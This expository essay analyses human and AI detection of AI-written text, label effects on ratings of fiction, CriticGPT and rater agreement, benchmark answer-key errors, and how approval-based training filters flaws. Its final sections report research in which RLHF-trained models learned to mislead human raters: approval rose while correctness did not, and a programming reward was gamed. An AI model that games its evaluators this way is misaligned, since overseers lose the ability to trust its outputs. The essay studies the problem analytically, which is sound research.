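In one study, 3,824 people each read a short story about a social situation, such as a deception or a misunderstanding, followed by a question about it and two answers, one from a human and one from an AI. Each person made one judgment, with half asked to pick out the AI's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also took the test as judges.

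Picking the AI's answer and picking the human's should be equally hard, because identifying one identifies the other. If a judge favors the AI's answer whichever one they are asked to pick, their d′ score will rise on the first task and fall on the second by about the same amount. The average of the two scores therefore estimates how well the judge can tell the answers apart, and half the difference estimates their bias towards the AI's answer.

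| Judge | Author of AI answers | d′, find the AI | d′, find the human | Average | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | −0.16 | 0.95 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 2.05 | 0.04 |

GPT-4's results almost entirely reflected a leaning. It tended to choose the longer answer, which was usually its own, whether it was asked to pick the AI's answer or the human's. People's results mostly reflected their sensitivity, which fell by more than half between GPT-4's answers and GPT-5's. The c values Zhao and colleagues report can't show a leaning towards the AI's answer, because they measure only whether judges favoured the first or the second position.

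These d′ values aren't comparable with the others in this section. Zhao and colleagues applied the formula for single items to choices between two answers, which inflates d′ by a factor of √2. They also calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only four judgments in each order. With so few judgments, their correction for extreme rates caps d′ at 2.56. Comparisons within the table are sound, since all four rows have the same problems.

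People struggled to identify GPT-5's answers largely because they missed cues that were in the text. A simple statistical model using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4's. People still relied heavily on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers but didn't distinguish GPT-5's. Frequent chatbot users did better when looking for GPT-5's answer, and they paid more attention to punctuation and typing errors. They had no advantage with GPT-4's answers, or when looking for the human's.

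### Does it matter if only a few readers can tell?

A few skilled readers' ability to spot AI text is irrelevant when the question is how a text affects people who read it once, without help. To predict how many voters will take an AI-written post for a neighbour's opinion, we need to know how often ordinary voters recognise AI text, and the experts' near-perfect record would be misleading. The same applies to predicting whether readers will enjoy a story.

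The reply is weaker when readers can warn one another. If one reader in 100 can recognise an AI-written product review, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 independent readers will. The others would still have to believe the warning, and a reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, as the four weaker readers in Russell and colleagues' study showed. A reader with a good record on texts of known origin would be more credible.

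It also matters how long the text has to pass as human. A writer who passes off AI work as their own today may later have to fool better software and readers with years more experience of chatbots. GPT-4o could barely distinguish the AI prose in Desai and colleagues' sample from human prose, but two years later Fable 5.2 could easily.

A teacher or editor who wants to catch undisclosed AI use can choose which reader or detector checks the text, so the average reader's accuracy doesn't matter to them. But they have to consider how often the checker wrongly flags human writing as well as how much AI text it catches. One of the five experts caught 88% of the AI articles across all five batches and wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. If AI had written 5 of 100 student essays, a reader with those rates would catch about 4 of them and falsely accuse about 11 students.

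The reply is no defence of the claim that AI text is *indistinguishable* from human text. That claim is about the text, so one reader who can reliably tell the two apart refutes it.

### Recognising AI is not finding errors

Spotting AI authorship is a different skill from spotting errors. Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had received full marks, so that judges couldn't identify the AI by its mistakes. GPT-5 was still good at telling the AI's answers from the others, using differences unrelated to correctness, such as punctuation.

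The experts studied by Russell and colleagues mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They mentioned quotations in 22%, often because everyone in an article spoke in the same formal way. They didn't seem to rely much on factual accuracy, so the researchers didn't examine it. A model that writes a news story from a headline hasn't interviewed anyone, so a quotation in it may well be invented, which is a serious flaw. Readers can find this flaw only by checking whether the person said the words, because if they judge by sound they will miss a lively invention and suspect a stilted remark that someone really made.

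Skill at recognising AI can look like skill at finding errors. Suppose that 30% of AI articles and 10% of human articles contain a false statement, and that readers check an even mix of the two. If they flagged articles only for sounding like AI, at the experts' rates, they would flag 70% of the articles with false statements and 42% of those without. Their d′ for errors would be 0.73, even though they hadn't noticed any errors. If they checked only AI articles, they would flag 93% of both groups, and their d′ would be 0.

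## Short stories that readers cannot identify and rate highly

The quality of a short story depends largely on how readers respond to it, whereas a news article with an invented quotation is flawed even if every reader enjoys it. When readers rate an AI story highly and find nothing wrong with it, their judgment is therefore better evidence that the output is good than the raters' judgment was in the earlier cases. But readers may be responding to something other than the text, or overlooking something that would spoil their enjoyment if they noticed it.

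### Six stories and 1,682 readers

*Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026, reports three experiments by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. In the first, each person read one of six short stories. People had written three, and ChatGPT had written three on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers told half the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. The readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

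Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that 1,682 readers rated AI stories 6% higher in quality and 8% more engaging than human ones. Believing that a person had written a story raised its ratings by about 3%.

How much a 6% difference matters depends on how much readers disagree. Suppose readers give the human stories an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The AI stories would then average 4.77, which is 0.21 standard deviations higher. If we picked one reader of each kind of story at random, the reader of the AI story would have liked their story more about 56% of the time.

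The study had many readers but only six stories, three by ChatGPT and three by people. There are 20 ways to choose three stories out of six, so if authorship made no difference, the three AI stories would still take the top three places one time in 20. Adding readers would make the comparison of these six stories more precise, but researchers would need more stories to learn how ChatGPT's fiction generally compares with people's. The result also depends on which human writers the researchers choose, since readers are more likely to rate an AI story above an amateur's than above one by Chekhov.

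In the other two experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) gives only the lower figure, as "four in 10". If random guessing would be right 50% of the time and each experiment had about half the people, 39% is too low to be chance. Those readers must have misread some cue, as viewers sometimes do with AI faces. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

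Since guesses about authorship don't measure quality, the evidence that the AI stories are good comes from the ratings.

### The same story under two names

Researchers can test how an author's name affects a rating by keeping the text the same. In an experiment that Abel and Johnson describe in *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, everyone read the same story by GPT-4, but half believed a person had written it. Any difference between the two groups, beyond chance, must come from the label.

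Justin Berg and his colleagues used this design in a long series of experiments. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the first five, in which people rated poems and stories by ChatGPT. Readers consistently gave lower ratings when they thought a machine had written the text, even as the researchers varied the point of view and emotional tone and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots. In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Berg says that presenting the work as a collaboration or making the AI seem more human did not reliably reduce the penalty either.

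Readers marked down stories labeled as AI-written even when a person had written them, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) measured a bias of 13.7 points towards work with a human label. It also found that the same features could count for a passage under one label and against it under the other. For example, a reader might take a plain sentence for restraint in a human author and for blandness in a chatbot. The label therefore did more than lower every rating by the same amount, which would have acted like a change in threshold and left the stories in the same order. The paper also cites an experiment in which readers found metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when they thought a famous poet rather than a computer program had written them.

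The words are identical under both labels, so the difference in ratings can't be evidence of a flaw in them. Some people would still deny that the difference is a bias. They may value a story partly because somebody lived through something and chose to write about it, and Weisberg herself argues that writing serves purposes beyond the finished product, such as self-expression. Labelled ratings are also the right ones for some purposes. A publisher who wants to predict how an openly AI-written book will sell needs to know how readers react to the label, and Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals after accusations of using AI.

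### When a rating is really blind

When stories are labeled truthfully, comparing their ratings mixes the effect of the text with the effect of the label. The table shows how this would affect the quality ratings in Sears and Weisberg's first experiment if the label had the same effect on both kinds of story. Ratings are scaled so that a human-written story labeled as ChatGPT's scores 100.

| Story | Readers think ChatGPT wrote it | Readers think a person wrote it |
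|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100 | 103 |
| AI-written | 106 | 109 |

The AI stories would lead by 3 points (106 to 103) if every label were truthful and by 9 (109 to 100) if every label were swapped. Sears and Weisberg used all four combinations, so they could average over the labels and recover the 6-point lead. AI stories with a human label have the highest rating in the table, as they did in the experiment.

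Averaging this way gives a fair comparison only if the label affects both kinds of story equally, and it might not if a label can make readers see a merit as a fault. A safer method is to have some readers rate the stories without any label. Dataconomy describes such an experiment with poems, in which 696 people were told that the poems were by humans, told that they were by AI, or told nothing about the author. Readers who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower, while those told nothing often rated the AI poems above the human ones. Brian Porter, one of the researchers, suggested that the average reader prefers poems that are easier to understand.

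The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got a similar result with fiction. He posted eight unlabelled stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by AI and four by well-known authors, and asked readers to rate each one and guess its origin. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters gave the AI stories higher ratings on average. Well-known authors are a harder comparison than most writers, although a good novelist may not be especially good at 350-word stories. The voters chose to take part and may not be typical readers, but followers of a fantasy author are closer to the audience for such stories than a general sample would be.

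Readers can still wonder who wrote a story when the label is removed. The frequent ChatGPT users in the previous section flagged 93% of AI articles and 3% of human ones as AI-written. If readers recognised AI stories that well and took 3% off every story they thought was by AI, the AI stories would lose about 2.8% on average and the human stories 0.1%. The supposedly blind ratings would then include nearly the whole label effect. Readers who guess at chance suspect both kinds of story equally often, so their suspicions leave the comparison roughly fair. Ratings are therefore more trustworthy as judgments of the text when readers can't identify the AI stories.

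### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Ordinary readers might like an AI story only because they haven't read enough to notice its flaws. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares their judgments with those of experts. Professionally trained writers and language models wrote in the style of critically acclaimed authors, and both groups of readers compared the results.

The researchers either put instructions and any examples in a model's prompt (in-context prompting) or fine-tuned the model on an author's complete works.

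| Readers | Human writing against prompted AI | Human writing against fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | Preferred AI | Preferred AI |
| Experts | Strongly preferred human | Preferred AI |

Experts and lay readers disagreed about the prompted AI texts but agreed about the fine-tuned ones. A survey of lay readers alone would not have shown what experts disliked in the prompted texts.

Other readers with literary experience have also ranked work by prompted AI below human work. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos asked 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing to rank endings to 25 Japanese stories. Endings written by a person and an AI together ranked highest, followed by human endings, AI endings from a detailed prompt, and AI endings from a bare instruction.

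The experts may have disliked prompted AI because they saw flaws that lay readers missed, or only because they had different tastes. To find out, a researcher could show lay readers the experts' criticisms and have them reread the texts. If a reader then finds a phrase stale and likes the story less, the expert has pointed out a flaw by that reader's own standard. If the reader sees what the expert means but enjoys the story just as much, it is hard to say what the reader had missed. Some people will defer to any expert, so a control group should get equally confident criticisms of passages that the experts admired.

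The experts might also have marked the prompted texts down because they recognised them as AI-written. Fine-tuning could then have changed their minds by removing the signs of AI, without making the writing any better. Swapping the labels would test this. If the experts still preferred the human texts when they believed a chatbot had written them, they would be marking the prompted texts down for the writing itself.

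### Why agreement between the groups counts for more

Lay readers and experts probably miss different flaws. Lay readers may enjoy a plot without knowing it is overused, and experts may admire a difficult story that would bore most people. Approval from both groups is therefore stronger evidence than approval from only one of them or from two groups of the same kind.

For example, suppose 100 stories are good, 100 are stale and 100 are dull. A panel of lay readers approves 90% of the good stories, 90% of the stale ones and 30% of the dull ones. An expert panel approves 90% of the good stories, 30% of the stale ones and 90% of the dull ones. Within each kind of story, the panels make their mistakes independently.

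| Panels that must approve | Good stories approved | Stale stories approved | Dull stories approved | Share of approved stories that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lay panel | 90 | 90 | 30 | 43% |
| One expert panel | 90 | 30 | 90 | 43% |
| Two lay panels | 81 | 81 | 9 | 47% |
| One lay and one expert panel | 81 | 27 | 27 | 60% |

A second lay panel hardly helps, because it likes the same stale stories as the first. An expert panel is no more accurate overall, but it rejects most of those stories.

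This makes the result for fine-tuned AI the best evidence so far that AI can write good prose. But readers compared the AI output with other writers' imitations of acclaimed authors, not with the authors' own work. Choosing the better of two imitations doesn't show that either is good, or that the same model could come up with a story worth telling.

The experts seem to have found their own verdicts hard to accept. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers who learned that they had preferred AI writing said that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it, not in its aesthetic quality. That may be a sincere view about why writing matters, but the judgments they made about the prose without knowing who wrote it still stand.

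### Sameness across many stories

Experts and lay readers could both miss a flaw that is visible only across many stories. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 50,000 AI stories to test whether narrative choices alone, without clues from style, distinguish them from human ones. According to 404 Media's summary, *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, AI stories over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy plots with a single thread. Human stories have more complicated timelines and leave the main character's choices more morally ambiguous. Each model also has its own habits, such as ChatGPT's frequent use of dream sequences.

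The evidence doesn't fully support the headline, because a feature can reveal that AI wrote a story without making the story worse. Readers who like clarity may appreciate having the theme explained. A dream sequence can also be good in one story but tiresome by the sixth. If 30% of a model's stories and 5% of human stories had one, someone who read 20 of each would find about six dream sequences in the model's stories and one in the human stories. Someone who read a single story, as in Sears and Weisberg's first experiment, could not notice the repetition.

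To test whether sameness matters to readers, a researcher could give each person 20 unlabelled stories in random order and ask for a rating after each. One group would read stories by a single model, another would read stories by 20 different human writers, and a third would read stories by a single human writer. If the model's sameness bothers readers, ratings should fall faster in the first group than in the other two. The third group is important because human writers have habits too, and many readers buy an author's next book hoping for more of the same.

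### Enjoyment that may not last

Readers in these experiments rated the stories soon after a first reading. A story that is easy to follow may do better then but offer less on a second reading or be less memorable a month later. A researcher could contact the same readers after a month, still without telling them who wrote the story, and ask what they remembered and whether they had recommended it to anyone. The readers could also choose between another story by the same author and one by somebody else. If the AI stories lost their lead, the first ratings would have measured a real but short-lived preference.

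Sales are weak evidence of how AI books do outside experiments. Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Readers may have enjoyed them less and told their friends, but most people decide to buy a book before reading it. Writers who use AI may also spend less on covers and advertising, or put off buyers who suspect they use it. The comparison also leaves out AI books without detectable signs, which may be the better ones. Comparing the same authors' books before and after they started using AI would remove some of these differences. The share of buyers who go on to buy an author's next book would be better evidence of enjoyment than sales of the first.

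## Training answers that raters had called flawless

An answer about Python code can please its reader and still be wrong. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. A rater who approves a flawed answer therefore helps train the model to repeat the flaw.

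In 2024 OpenAI used a model called CriticGPT to look for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer, and writes a critique that quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the study. CriticGPT was built from GPT-4, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, but it is still a useful example of how little two raters' agreement can prove.

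### Bugs that contractors missed

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. They could decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function should have returned n separate empty lists. The altered version returned n references to a single list, so adding an item to one would add it to all. OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder for the models in particular to find.

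Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without help. Raters who had read the description of the bug judged whether each critique mentioned it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the critique. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, starting with the most important:

- The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments.
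- They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
- Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

Like some of the BMJ's reviewers, the contractors may have stopped early or left out problems they noticed. Part of the models' lead could therefore come from commenting more readily. The models' critiques contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the contractors' did, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

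Planted bugs can't show how many of ChatGPT's natural errors the contractors missed. OpenAI also used natural bugs, but only ones that a contractor had already caught, and these were easier to spot. The errors that matter most for training are natural ones that nobody caught, and any such errors would be in the answers that raters had called flawless.

### Why a second rater's agreement proved little

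McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique many training answers that raters had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

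The 6% objection rate doesn't show how many of the answers had serious flaws, because raters who miss the same flaws add little to each other's verdicts. Suppose the second contractor rates 1,000 answers and objects to 60. Perhaps only those 60 have serious flaws. Or perhaps 400 do, of which 60 have flaws that a contractor could notice on a second look and 340 have flaws that neither contractor knows enough to see. The contractors would agree on 94% of the answers in either case.

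Contractors who ignored the content could also have produced the 6%. If every contractor gave poor ratings to a random 6% of answers, a second contractor would object to 6% of the answers the first had called flawless and also to 6% of those the first had criticised. To rule this out, we would need to know how often second contractors object to the criticised answers. A rate well above 6% would show that both contractors were responding to something in the answers, although it might be length or tone rather than accuracy.

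Agreement also depends on what raters already know. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better. They agreed much more when OpenAI had given them a description of a planted bug to look for. The description gave them a common standard, which the two contractors rating a "flawless" answer did not have.

### What the 24% leaves out

The 24% figure applies only to answers that CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged 400 of 1,000 answers, contractors would confirm serious problems in 96, or 9.6% of the total. If it flagged 100, they would confirm only 24, fewer than the 60 that a second contractor would object to without help. The two methods would find equal numbers if CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers. The overall flaw rate could be higher than any of these figures, since CriticGPT misses flaws too.

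*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical indicator to look for wrong answer keys in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Of the questions that the indicator flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no objectively right answer, compared with 3% of the others. If the indicator flagged 5% of a benchmark's questions, about 7% of all the questions would have one of these faults, and about two-fifths of the faulty questions would be unflagged.

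Selection also makes it unfair to compare the 24% with the 6%. CriticGPT may have flagged the worst answers, and unaided contractors might have objected to more than 6% of those. OpenAI could have checked by giving the flagged answers to contractors who hadn't seen the critiques. Any remaining difference would be due to the critiques.

### Better sensitivity or a lower threshold?

Even that difference might not mean that critiques help people see flaws. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about an invented problem. A critique might also make a rater more willing to mark an answer down, whether or not the criticism is correct.

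The table shows two ways critiques could raise the share of answers that raters object to from 6% to 24%. It assumes that the flagged answers are no worse than the others, so selection does not contribute to the increase.

| | Raters become readier to flag | Raters become better at seeing flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with serious flaws | 10% | 30% |
| Flawed answers flagged, no critique | 33% | 13% |
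| Sound answers flagged, no critique | 3% | 3% |
| Flawed answers flagged, with critique | 71% | 73% |
| Sound answers flagged, with critique | 19% | 3% |
| d′ without and with critique | 1.4 and 1.4 | 0.8 and 2.5 |

About 70% of the objections that raters make after reading a critique are unfounded in the first column, compared with about 9% in the second. A tester could tell the two cases apart by giving raters critiques of answers known to be sound. These critiques would have to allege problems as confidently as critiques of flawed answers do. Raters who had only become more willing to object would then object to 19% of the sound answers, while raters who had become better at seeing flaws would object to 3%.

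When OpenAI's contractors used CriticGPT's comments as a starting point for their own reviews, they often deleted some. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. But they contained more invented problems than unaided reviews did, so a lower threshold for reporting problems could still explain part of the gain in thoroughness.

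OpenAI also reported that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform" those without it 60% of the time. That figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted review, so it doesn't measure how often each reviewer was right.

McAleese and colleagues came closest to the missing control in an experiment with competition programming problems. They paired a solution that passed its tests with one that failed, and had a critic comment on both. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Choosing between two solutions measures sensitivity without depending on a person's threshold for calling a solution flawed. The critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' choices.

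Some of the 24% may still have been real flaws. The problems were hard enough that ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs at all. It was also an early version, without the search procedure that made later critiques more thorough. But the part of the study best able to show a gain in sensitivity did not show one.

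### Reviewing both correct and buggy code

Researchers have since run the full control with AI models as reviewers. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short programs, some correct and some buggy. Under one prompt, the models had to give only a verdict, and under another they also had to give an explanation and a fix. The study uses newer models to repeat an earlier one by Jin and Chen. The d′ values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from average rates.

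| Reviewers and labels | Prompt | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, original labels | Verdict only | 88.5% | 41.9% | 1.4 |
| Older models, original labels | Explain and fix | 92.1% | 60.7% | 1.1 |
| Newer models, original labels | Verdict only | 93.2% | 14.9% | 2.5 |
| Newer models, original labels | Explain and fix | 94.4% | 20.3% | 2.4 |
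| Newer models, corrected labels | Verdict only | 99.0% | 3.7% | 4.1 |
| Newer models, corrected labels | Explain and fix | 99.2% | 5.9% | 4.0 |

When asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected more programs, both correct and buggy. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the request mostly lowered their threshold for rejecting a program. A study that used only buggy programs would have recorded a small improvement. The newer models had a much higher d′ than the older ones on the same programs and labels.

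The last two rows show how hard it is to find answers that are "known to be sound". Farrag first checked the programs against the strongest public tests and removed those with doubtful labels. Later checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed, and many of these defects involved unusual inputs, such as very large or negative numbers. In 29 of 39 cases from one round of checks, a model that rejected the program had already identified the defect, so Farrag's first analysis had counted a correct detection as a false alarm.

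The corrected labels may make the models look better than they are, because Farrag mainly searched for defects in programs that a model had rejected. Defects that every model missed would be more likely to remain undetected. The set of programs also changed between the original and corrected labels, so not all of the rise in d′ comes from fixing labels.

### Errors that survived expert review

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is a closer parallel to the 6%. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Before the 2026 audit, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within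 reach for today's models*).

In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

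If the second reviewers in 2024 had judged a similar set of problems by the same standard, they would have caught only about one flawed problem in eight. That figure is rough because Epoch AI had expanded the benchmark and the later review may have counted smaller errors. But the gap between 5% and 42% is too large for a second review to have reliably shown how many errors remained. These corrections are also firmer evidence than the 24% from CriticGPT, because Epoch AI had to identify what was wrong with a problem before repairing it.

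Expert reviewers have also missed faults in software benchmarks. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

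OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 broken. The engineers had to form their own view before reading the AI's analysis, which should have made them less likely to defer to it. However, they reviewed none of the 445 unflagged tasks, so we don't know how often they would have called an unflagged task broken.

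The same has happened with science questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and AI models to check the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of advanced knowledge. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an AI audit of ScienceAgentBench, a human-reviewed set of scientific programming tasks. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the defects the audit found, including some that made tasks impossible. A comparable audit of 50 complex tasks with five models cost under $15.

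The error rates in these questions and tests show that several experts can approve the same faulty item. They don't measure how often AI answers are wrong, because people wrote most of the questions and tests.

### Better critics can still share blind spots

AI critics have improved quickly since CriticGPT. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one model found 99% in papers with a single error. A current critic would probably find flaws that CriticGPT missed in the same "flawless" answers. But the 99% applies only to errors like those in the test.

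Agreement among several critics is no safer than agreement among several people if the critics make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions.

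Models can also learn the raters' mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of a large collection of labelled document pages. An automatic error detector trained on the existing labels caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong ones. Many of the errors followed a consistent pattern, so the detector had learned to treat them as correct. Seven annotators worked for about two years on the review that found these errors. CriticGPT could have had a similar weakness, because OpenAI trained it to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

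Agreement between models can be good evidence that an answer is wrong, yet still miss most errors. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. In 69 cases, all 12 models chose the same answer and the official key had a different one. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). But an earlier expert review had found 85 wrong keys, and the models all agreed on a different answer for only 34 of them.

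Unanimous answers to medical questions were less reliable. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI candidates answered each question, and between 13% and 22% of their unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, as were 79% on the hardest benchmark. The researchers then showed the models evidence against their unanimous answers, whether right or wrong, much as OpenAI could have shown contractors critiques of sound answers. The models abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The challenge therefore made the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still kept at least 73% of the wrong answers.

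## Models trained on human approval

Training a model on raters' approval can make those raters' later checks of it less reliable. The training tends to remove the flaws they catch and leave the ones they miss, so a hit rate measured on ordinary outputs may no longer apply.

### How approval filters flaws

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are sound, 15% have an obvious flaw and 15% have a hidden one. A rater flags 90% of the answers with obvious flaws, but only 10% of those with hidden flaws and 10% of the sound ones. The developers train the model so that its new answers have the same mix as the answers the rater passed, and then repeat the process.

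| | Original model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 70% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Answers with an obvious flaw | 15% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Answers with a hidden flaw | 15% | 17.3% | 17.6% |
| Rater's hit rate | 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Rater's d′ | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The rater judges the same way throughout. The first round improves the answers, cutting the flawed share from 30% to 19%. The second barely helps, because hidden flaws pass as often as sound answers do. Suppose someone measured the rater's error rates on the original answers and used them to correct the flag rate after two rounds. They would estimate that 0.4% of the answers were flawed, when the true share is 18%. Planting errors in the new answers might not reveal the mistake, because planted errors haven't gone through the same selection.

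Real training can also change the answers themselves. If a rater trusts a confident tone, the model can learn to use one whether it is right or wrong. The rater would then be less suspicious of both sound and flawed answers and would flag fewer of each. The measured threshold, c, would rise even though the rater had not become more lenient. If training reduced suspicion of flawed answers more than of sound ones, the two curves would move closer together and d′ would fall.

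People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so most developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and use its scores instead. The reward model has weaknesses of its own, and outputs that exploit only those may look absurd to a person. But both the reward model and human raters will fail to catch outputs that exploit a weakness they share.

### Raters before and after training

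*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens to real people. Participants judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks with a known ground truth.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes. The passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, which few people could read in that time.

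In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average. The ten raters were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for one task and 20 for the other, and dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, including some who simply agreed with the model. The remaining raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so an answer of "unsure" counted as flagging the output.

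The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgments of this kind of argument. The other, a general reward model, had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

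| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The paper calls approving a wrong output a "false positive" because it treats "correct" as the positive verdict. This report treats flagging an output as the positive verdict, so it calls the same error a miss.

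Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each kind of training. Each question in the question-answering task had only one wrong answer, so both versions of the model must have chosen it. The raters therefore judged the same wrong answers from both versions, and the share who accepted them rose by 24 percentage points because the arguments for them had changed.

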